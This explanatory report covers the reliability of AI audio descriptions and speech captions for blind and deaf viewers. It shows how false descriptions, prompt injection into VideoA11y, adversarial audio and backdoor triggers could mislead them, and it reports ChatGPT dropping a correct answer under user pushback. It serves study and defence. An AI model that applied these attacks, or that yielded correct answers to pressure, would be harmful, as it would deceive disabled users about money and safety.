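A blind viewer can also question the model about its description. Chang and colleagues gave ChatGPT's live video feature to eight people, six of them blind, and asked them to identify products and find their way around unfamiliar places. ChatGPT could read clear labels, and correctly told one participant which of three chocolate bars contained the most cocoa. Another participant held up two bottles of ruby grapefruit spray, and ChatGPT named the scent correctly. When she asked whether it was sure the scent wasn't peppermint citrus, it changed its answer. When she asked again, it kept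 the new answer and said that the label read peppermint citrus.

A participant in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) liked being able to challenge an assistant. The participant might ask whether a shirt was really red, and the assistant would apologise and say that it was maroon. But a listener hears much the same apology when the model corrects a mistake as when it accepts a wrong suggestion.

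Sakib and colleagues interviewed six people and found that they often blamed themselves for a model's errors, assuming they had held the camera badly or had too little light. This is often a reasonable guess. In tests by Garg and colleagues, the best model identified 98 per cent of products in good photos taken by blind people, but only 75 per cent in photos with problems such as blur or poor framing. But if people expect bad photos to cause errors, they are unlikely to suspect an attack or report one.

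The interviewees also checked more carefully when a mistake would matter. One didn't care whether a can held Coke or Pepsi but would double-check a medicine, and usually took three or four photos from different angles to be sure. Another scanned a product's barcode first and compared the result with the description. A third called a human volunteer about money or documents if the software behaved strangely.

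In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) found a similar pattern among 19 people, who used AI for everyday tasks but preferred to ask a person medical, financial and navigation questions. One participant caught a wrong measurement because they already knew the subject. People often ask about topics they don't know well, which makes the answers harder for them to judge. The two interview studies share two researchers and recruited mainly through the same organisation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies.

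The survey by Garg and colleagues suggests people don't always check generated descriptions when the stakes are high. More than half of respondents leaned towards human help when safety mattered most, but 45 per cent would mostly or almost always use only AI to read a medicine label, and more than half rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. One respondent only discovered that the software had misidentified a medicine because the prescription was taking too long to finish. Another said the software had described canned pears as peaches, to which her husband was very allergic.

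Privacy is one reason blind people may rely on AI instead of asking another person. About 56 per cent of respondents would mostly use only AI when privacy mattered most, for instance because they would be embarrassed to discuss the matter with someone. A false description of something private is therefore less likely to reach anyone who could correct it.

### What VideoA11y's accuracy ratings measure

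The VideoA11y method generates descriptions of recorded videos for blind viewers. It selects frames that show changes in the video and gives them to a model along with 42 guidelines drawn from professional audio description. In Li, Padmanabhuni and colleagues (2025), *VideoA11y*, 40 blind or low-vision people compared its descriptions with ones that untrained people had written for existing video collections. Each person rated the descriptions of five videos on a ten-point scale, without knowing who or what had written them.

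| Quality | Meaning | Untrained people | VideoA11y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Gives detailed but concise information about people, objects and settings | 5.43 | 8.54 |
| Objective | Reports only what is visible, without opinions or assumptions | 5.79 | 8.33 |
| Accurate | Gets details such as colours and positions right | 5.59 | 8.09 |
| Clear | Is easy to follow | 5.29 | 8.36 |

The participants preferred VideoA11y's description in 180 of 200 comparisons, which is good evidence that they found the generated descriptions more useful. The accuracy score is harder to interpret, because people who cannot see a shirt cannot tell whether the description gives its colour correctly. Only six of the participants were completely blind, so some of the others may have been able to check a few details by eye.

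The high ratings from blind viewers show only that the descriptions fitted what the viewers could hear and, in some cases, partly see. A false description that fitted the soundtrack equally well could earn the same score. Li and colleagues treat the ratings as further evidence of accuracy because, they argue, blind viewers pay close attention to the soundtrack and notice when a description contradicts it. Better evidence comes from the sighted participants in other parts of the study, who watched the videos and gave VideoA11y more than 4.2 out of 5 for accuracy.

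The style of a description also gives viewers little warning that software wrote it. Seven professional describers preferred VideoA11y's descriptions to those written by trained people for 33 of 47 videos. When asked which descriptions came from software, three couldn't tell and four wrongly chose the human ones.

VideoA11y can also start from a human-written description and improve it, which reduces invented details. Li and colleagues warn that this makes the method vulnerable to injection attacks, because the existing description may contain false or harmful content. VideoA11y could then repeat content from a careless or malicious contributor in fluent, professional prose.

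### A charity appeal with a false account number

Suppose a charity posts a video after a flood. The narrator says the account number for donations is on the screen, and eight digits appear for five seconds while music plays. The audio description reads the digits out.

The easiest attack is to change the digits in the description. A dishonest volunteer, or a re-poster who supplies his own description file, could do this without having to deceive a model. Blind viewers would then hear the attacker's number, and sighted viewers would have no reason to complain because the picture still shows the correct one.

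If a model writes the description, the attacker could try an adversarial perturbation. He would have to control all eight digits in the model's output, which is probably harder than forging a loose description of a scene. Audio attacks that aimed for an exact web address had trouble transferring to commercial models. He could instead visibly replace the number in the picture. The model would then read out the false number, but sighted viewers would see it too, and one of them might notice that it was wrong.

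An ordinary misreading of an account number would do less harm than a targeted attack. If a model gets one digit wrong, the payment will probably fail or go to a stranger. Eight random digits would have a one in 100 million chance of matching the attacker's account number.

The table applies the checks that blind people described in the studies to this video.

| Check | Would it expose the false number? |
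|---|---|
| Compare the description with the sound | No, because the narrator never reads out the number |
| Rely on what one already knows | Only if the viewer knows the charity's account |
| Pause and ask an assistant | Probably, if the attacker changed only the description text; less likely if he altered the picture |
| Play the video again | No, because the file stays the same |
| Try a second app | Perhaps, unless it uses the same model |
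| Ask a sighted person | Yes, if that person compares the screen with the description and the picture shows the real number |

When the narrator mentions a number, the listener at least knows there is one to check, but an omission may give no such hint. If a cleaning video shows the warning "Do not mix with bleach" on screen but never speaks it, and the description leaves it out, the listener has no reason to ask about it. The experiments with hidden scenes suggest that omissions are also easier to cause than false statements.

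None of these user studies included a deliberate attack, so the danger such attacks pose to blind viewers is still an inference. Only an experiment could show how many people would notice a forged description or act on it.

### Altered videos and altered surroundings

An attacker who alters an online video can reach everyone who plays it, and can test the file beforehand on the same apps the victims use. To mislead a live camera, the attacker has to place something in front of it, such as a sticker on a label or a printed patch like the one that made a captioning model report a bird. This reaches only people who pass that spot or pick up that object.

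Blind people can check their surroundings in more ways than they can check a recording. In Chang and colleagues' study, participants traced walls and tables with their hands and listened for people using a door. Those with canes seldom asked ChatGPT about hallway obstacles that the cane could detect. A false claim that a corridor is clear may therefore not deceive a blind person for long. A false description of a label is more dangerous, because two medicine bottles can feel identical.

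Scanning the barcode is a good check if the attacker has covered only the product's name. Taking photos from several angles is less reliable. It helps against errors caused by glare or a bad view, but attackers can design a printed patch to work from many angles, and a false label reads the same in every photo. A badly focused photo might disrupt a finely computed pattern, just as low resolution weakened the printed patch in earlier tests, but it would also make the ordinary description less reliable.

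Mistakes about a blind person's surroundings can cause immediate harm. ChatGPT told one participant that there was a staircase behind her when there was none. It told another that an elevator should be behind a wooden door, and later said it had assumed this from typical building layouts. Its tone stayed cheerful while it gave wrong directions, and one participant complained of a false sense of security. The app showed a warning against using live video for navigation or health and safety decisions, but the warning disappeared quickly and screen readers could not read it.

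These tests used an early version of the feature, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. Users would then get less practice noticing errors, which could make a rare forged description more convincing.

### Comparing several descriptions

One way to warn users is to state the model's confidence, for example as a 20 per cent chance of error. Chen and colleagues note that many commercial models don't provide confidence scores, and that a single score cannot show which part of a long description is doubtful. An attack can also raise a model's confidence in a false answer, as the attacks on guard models do.

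Chen and colleagues instead tested whether disagreements between models could reveal errors. They gave 15 blind and low-vision people descriptions of nine difficult photos and diagrams. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had each described every picture three times. Participants received one of a picture's descriptions, a list of all nine descriptions, or a combined version that showed where they agreed and differed. Participants had up to four minutes per picture to name any claims that seemed unreliable.

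| | One description | List of nine | Combined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per picture, on average | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| False claims correctly flagged, in total | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims correctly flagged, in total | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Sound claims wrongly flagged, in total | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined version as with a single description, and found nine times as many false ones. Their flagging was about as accurate in both cases. About 77 per cent of the claims they flagged with the combined version were false or speculative, compared with 75 per cent with a single description.

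The single descriptions gave participants poor cues for spotting errors. They mostly flagged claims for lacking detail, and one participant trusted a chart description because it had no words such as "perhaps", although it was among the descriptions with the most errors. A forged description can easily be detailed and free of hedging. With the combined version, participants flagged 118 claims, 112 of them because of disagreement.

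Most participants liked the comparison, and 11 of the 15 ranked a short summary of agreements and differences first. But the researchers had chosen difficult pictures and asked people to look for errors. In daily life, people may not want to hear a comparison of nine descriptions for a simple object such as a can of soup. The method also sometimes cast doubt on a correct detail because only one model had mentioned it.

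The study covered only still images. For recorded videos, Chen and colleagues suggest letting the viewer pause and compare descriptions of a frame, a scene or the whole video. Live video leaves less time for this, so they propose signalling doubt with a change in the voice, such as a higher pitch.

Comparing descriptions from several models exposes an attack only if at least one model gives a different answer. Suppose an altered picture has a 30 per cent chance of making each of three models state the same false account number. If the models fail independently, all three will state it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³), and the user will hear a disagreement in another 63 per cent of cases. If they always fail together, all three will state it 30 per cent of the time and the user will never hear a disagreement. Real models probably fall somewhere in between. Two apps that run on the same model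 offer little extra protection. A comparison should use models with different vision encoders, because one attack is less likely to fool them all.

Comparing descriptions from several models can do more harm than relying on a single description when every model makes the same mistake. One participant said that she felt "pretty secure" about statements the models agreed on. She would presumably trust a false number more if three models gave it than if only one did.

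Some attacks would produce this agreement without any model misreading the video. If someone reposting the video visibly replaces the charity's account number, or a thief sticks a new payment code over the real one in a shop, every good model will report the same false information. Their agreement shows that the number is in the picture, but doesn't show who owns the account. A donor can check that by getting the number from the charity, through a website or phone number that doesn't come from the video.

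## Speech captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers

A deaf person watching a charity's flood appeal can read the account number on the screen but depends on the captions for everything the narrator says. If the narrator warns people not to drink the tap water and the caption leaves out "not", the viewer may be unable to detect the mistake from the picture. An attacker can cause this error by editing the caption text, or by altering the audio so that speech recognition transcribes it incorrectly.

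### Captions written by viewers

Until 2020, YouTube let viewers write captions for other people's videos if the channel's owner turned the feature on. The owner could accept or reject each submission, but YouTube sometimes published one automatically after enough other viewers had reviewed it, according to Android Police (2020). In principle, attackers could have used a group of accounts to submit and approve false captions.

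YouTube stopped letting viewers submit captions on 28 September 2020. In a notice quoted by Tubefilter (2020), it said that creators and viewers had reported "spam, abuse, and low quality submissions" and that fewer than 0.001 per cent of channels had published viewers' captions in the previous month. The complaints show that outsiders misused caption text on a real platform, but not that anyone used it to deceive deaf viewers, since spam may be no more than an advertisement for another channel.

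The low usage figure is also a poor measure of how much the remaining captions mattered to the people who needed them. The Mighty's *YouTube Will Discontinue Community Captions Feature in September* (2020) quotes the creator Rikki Poynter, who objected that most disabled creators could neither write captions themselves nor pay for them.

After YouTube removed community-contributed captions, channel owners could still write their own, use automatic ones or use outside tools and services, according to a YouTube support page reproduced in Data Horde's *The Impact of YouTube Removing Community-Contributed Closed Captions* (2020). Today an owner can also invite subtitle editors. A stranger would therefore need an invitation, access to the owner's account or a job at a captioning service to change the text. But a channel that lost its volunteers and now relies on automatic captions is more exposed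 to caption errors caused by altered audio.

### Sound that produces a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, attacked DeepSpeech, an openly available speech recogniser from Mozilla. They chose ten incorrect transcriptions for each of 100 recordings and altered the audio to produce them. In every attempt, DeepSpeech's output matched the chosen transcription exactly.

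DeepSpeech divides a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, it computes the probability of every letter, a space and a blank. It then merges repeated letters and removes the blanks to get the text. Over three frames, five sequences produce the word "no": n-n-o, n-o-o, n-o-blank, n-blank-o and blank-n-o. The probability of "no" is the sum of the probabilities of these sequences. To forge a sentence, the attacker minimises

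‖δ‖² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t),

where x is the recording, δ is the change to it, t is the target sentence and ℓ is −log of the target's probability. The constant c has the same role as in Show-and-Fool.

On average, the change to a recording peaked 31 decibels below the recording's own peak, or at about 3 per cent of its amplitude. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. Computing one altered recording took about an hour on a single graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when they computed ten at once.

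They also made a speech recognizer transcribe five-second clips of classical music as sentences, using a change that peaked at about a tenth of the music's amplitude. In the shop clip, where loud music covers the voices, the guard's employer could try to make the captions include "Give me the money", and a deaf viewer would think the customer had said it. An attacker can also remove speech from the transcript by making the recognizer treat it as silence.

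Carlini and Wagner had white-box access to DeepSpeech and gave it the altered files directly rather than through a loudspeaker. In *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019), Qin, Carlini and colleagues reported that people could easily identify the changes in such earlier attacks, which also failed when played aloud. Qin's team hid its changes beneath louder parts of the recording, and tests with listeners confirmed that they were effectively imperceptible. The altered recordings still produced the chosen sentence every time. A further version also worked under simulated room acoustics.

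An attack on captions may work even if it is audible. Many deaf viewers will not hear a faint hiss, and hearing viewers who notice it have no particular reason to suspect the captions.

### A short sound that empties the transcript

Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, found that just 0.64 seconds of added sound can stop Whisper, OpenAI's openly available recogniser, from transcribing the speech that follows. Whisper writes a transcript piece by piece and finishes with a special end marker. The researchers searched for a sound a that makes the model write this marker first, by maximising the product

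P(end marker | a, x₁) × P(end marker | a, x₂) × … × P(end marker | a, x_J)

over J recordings of speech. Because the calculation covers many recordings, the attacker can place the same sound before speech that was not among them.

The researchers computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models. Each sound made its model return an empty transcript for 97.8 to 99.7 per cent of the test clips, whose transcripts otherwise averaged nearly 18 words. Random noise of the same length had no effect. The sounds also blocked transcription of more than 90 per cent of clips from three other collections, including talks and television broadcasts. They probably resemble static, but the study did not include a listening test.

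The main test clips averaged about six seconds. Whisper processes long recordings in 30-second segments, so a sound at the start of a video would presumably suppress captions only for the first segment, and the attacker would have to repeat it. The attack also tended to fail on longer clips. When it failed against one of the larger models, the transcripts still shrank from 43 words to 25 on average. Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, later made a less audible version of the sound that kept most of its effect on smaller Whisper models.

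Raina and colleagues warn that the method could hide speech from moderation systems, some of which rely on transcripts. They also think a sound computed for one model is unlikely to work on an unfamiliar one. A platform could therefore compare transcripts from different recognisers, though this costs more.

### Newer recognisers and commercial services

Defences can almost cancel the effect of the muting attack, but they do much less against a newer attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two attacks on a small Whisper model. The table gives the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

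| Defence | No attack | Muting attack | Newer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training | 5.7% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Removing high frequencies | 6.5% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| AudioPure, which cleans the sound before transcription | 6.2% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| PVP Vote, another method applied before transcription | 4.8% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

The muting attack adds noise, which most of these defences can counter. The newer attack instead rebuilds the speech. An encoder E turns a recording x into a list of features, the attacker adds a small change δ, and a second network V turns the result back into sound:

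x′ = V(E(x) + δ).

The features describe speech in a way that many recognisers share, so the attack also transfers better to other models. Recordings altered using the small model caused a word error rate of 53 per cent in a large Whisper model, and of 40 and 42 per cent in two recognisers with a different design. However, the attacker can't choose which wrong words appear in the captions. A deaf viewer would probably notice that half the words made no sense and stop relying on the captions.

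*IO-RAE* (2026) describes a test in which Google's commercial speech recognition service failed on altered versions of all 50 recordings it had previously transcribed correctly. The method is meant to protect private conversations, but an uploader could use it to spoil captions. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) describes tests of another transfer attack on services from OpenAI, ByteDance and the Chinese company iFlytek.

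### Sound played near a microphone

An attacker who uploads a video can alter the file itself. To change the captions of a live press conference, he might have to play a sound in the room, where echoes and other noise would distort it.

*GhostWord* (2026) reports a test of a backdoor attack, which requires the attacker to tamper with the model beforehand. The researchers played 50 English sentences through a loudspeaker together with a trigger sound and recorded both with a microphone. A Whisper model replaced the intended word with the attacker's word 89.2 per cent of the time, and changing one word is enough to reverse an instruction.

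*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* (Protopopov, 2026) reports that people can typically hear attacks that work through the air without a backdoor. People at a noisy event might not pay attention to the sound, but no published test appears to show an attacker in the room forcing a chosen sentence into the captions of a real broadcast.

### Invented passages without an attack

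Speech recognition can also add whole sentences by itself. For *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short segments of interviews with 437 people through OpenAI's Whisper service. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In April and May 2023, Whisper added text that nobody had spoken to its transcripts of 187 segments, or 1.4 per cent. The true rate was probably higher, because the researchers looked only for passages that changed when they ran the same segment twice.

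"Careless Whisper" classed 38 per cent of the transcripts with invented text as harmful, for instance because the text described violence or made up a person's illness. After one speaker described a ball coming through a window, Whisper added an invitation to visit the website of FEMA, the US disaster agency. Invented text appeared in 1.7 per cent of transcripts for speakers with aphasia and 1.2 per cent for other speakers. Long pauses in speech may explain part of the difference, because they leave the recogniser with only background noise.

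When the researchers retested Whisper on the 187 segments in December 2023, it invented text for only 12. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies invented no text for any of the 187. The comparison favours the competitors because the researchers had chosen segments on which Whisper had failed.

Later tests show that the problem continued and also affected systems besides Whisper. The table covers recordings without speech, so the correct transcript is empty.

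| Recogniser | Recordings that produced text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 40.3% | Barański and colleagues (2025) |
| Whisper large-v3, different recordings | 86.9% | Aparin and colleagues |
| The same, with a correction inside the model | 27.3% | Aparin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Seed-ASR | 25.2% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
| Funasr-ASR | 29.3% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |
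| A model trained to recognise its own uncertainty | 4.5% | *Whisper-Aware LLM* |

The first figure comes from *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), which cites the original study. The others come from *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) and *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026). The three studies used different recordings, so their rates cannot be used to rank the models. The rates also cannot be compared with the 1.4 per cent for interviews, where somebody was usually speaking. They matter most for videos with long stretches of music or noise, where a deaf viewer may read dialogue that never took place. An uploader could add such stretches on purpose, but could not predict what text the recogniser would produce.

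### Offensive words in captions for children

A single wrong word can also do harm. In *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022) examined about 7,000 videos from 24 children's YouTube channels, using YouTube's automatic captions and a second set they made with Amazon's transcription service. One transcript turned "brave like Heracles" into "rape like Heracles".

Nearly one video in ten had a highly inappropriate word in its Amazon transcript, its YouTube transcript or both. Most of these errors were in Amazon's transcripts, which YouTube's viewers never saw. The study's figures for individual channels add up to 813 for Amazon and 57 for YouTube. Two people listened to 100 of the passages and found that nobody had spoken the offensive word in any of them. Music, songs and children's voices were among the likely causes.

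Amazon's service often gave these wrong words high confidence scores, so a filter for uncertain words would have missed many of them. The researchers also used language models to predict the right word from its context, and the best model corrected 28 per cent of YouTube's errors and 25 per cent of Amazon's. Both services may have improved since 2022, so the counts are a poor guide to how often children encounter such words today.

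### What a deaf viewer can check

Ordinary errors make a forged caption harder to recognise. If a speech recogniser gets 5 per cent of words wrong and the errors are independent, it transcribes a 20-word instruction perfectly only 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). The National Association of the Deaf describes a long history of frustration with poor television captions, so many viewers know that captions can be wrong and may dismiss a suspicious word as another mistake. No published experiment appears to have measured how often deaf viewers notice a deliberately false caption.

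Viewers can notice missing captions when they see somebody talking and no text appears. Lip movements are less useful for checking individual words, because p, b and m look alike on the lips and "can" is hard to tell from "can't". Viewers get none of these clues when the narrator is off screen.

The picture may also contradict the caption. If the flood appeal shows a "Boil all water" sign, the viewer has reason to doubt a caption that describes the water as safe. A second speech recogniser would expose a change to the caption file, but altered sound might cause errors in both recognisers, just as an altered picture might cause errors in a blind viewer's second app.

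An on-screen sign-language interpreter is a better check on the captions for viewers who sign. The interpreter listens to the speaker directly, so a false caption file or an adversarial perturbation would not normally affect the interpretation.

Viewers of live news have little time for any of these checks. Each caption disappears after a few seconds, and a viewer who pauses to look for another source falls behind. In the first minutes of an emergency, there may be no other source. If an official says "Leave now" and the caption reads "Stay at home", a correction ten minutes later may come too late.

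### Captions generated on the viewer's device

Apple (2026) announced in May that its devices would generate subtitles for videos that have none. An iPhone, iPad, Mac or Apple TV transcribes the speech from the audio, so neither the uploader nor the platform supplies the text, and a false caption file cannot affect it.

But the subtitles appear automatically only when the video has no captions, so an uploader who supplies a false caption file can prevent the device from generating its own. The protection would be stronger if viewers could display both sets of captions and compare them.

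The uploader still controls the sound. An attacker could test altered recordings on the same kind of device without a platform noticing, and a recording that produced false subtitles might do so on every device with that recogniser. Private transcription also makes the attack harder to discover, because the platform never receives the false text. These risks are inferences from the design, and nobody appears to have published an attack on Apple's subtitles.

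### Caption quality rules in the United States

The US communications regulator, the FCC (2014), has set quality standards for captions on recorded, live and nearly live television. The standards cover accuracy, timing, completeness and placement (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FCC Adopts Closed Caption Quality Standards*, 2014). Accurate captions match the spoken words, and complete ones run for the whole programme.

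The standards do not set a maximum error rate. According to the National Association of the Deaf, captions must be accurate "to the fullest extent possible" for the type of programme, which allows for the difficulty of live captioning. A broadcaster might therefore be able to excuse one wrong word in a live report, even if that word reversed a safety instruction.

Programmes shown online must have captions at least as good as those on the television version, according to the Federal Register (2012). A video made only for YouTube has no television version to compare with.

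The rules deal with tampering only indirectly. A forged caption breaks the accuracy standard because it does not match the speech, whatever the cause. Television distributors must also generally pass on a programme's captions intact. Neither requirement is designed to stop an outsider who alters the sound before transcription.

Responsibility for such an attack may also be unclear. Under the FCC's *Closed Captioning of Video Programming* (2016), programme makers and distributors are each responsible for problems primarily within their control. If somebody plays a disruptive sound at a press conference, a broadcaster could argue that the cause was outside its control, although it chose the recogniser and decided whether a person should check the captions. Viewers can complain to the FCC, but a deaf viewer first has to find out that the caption was false.
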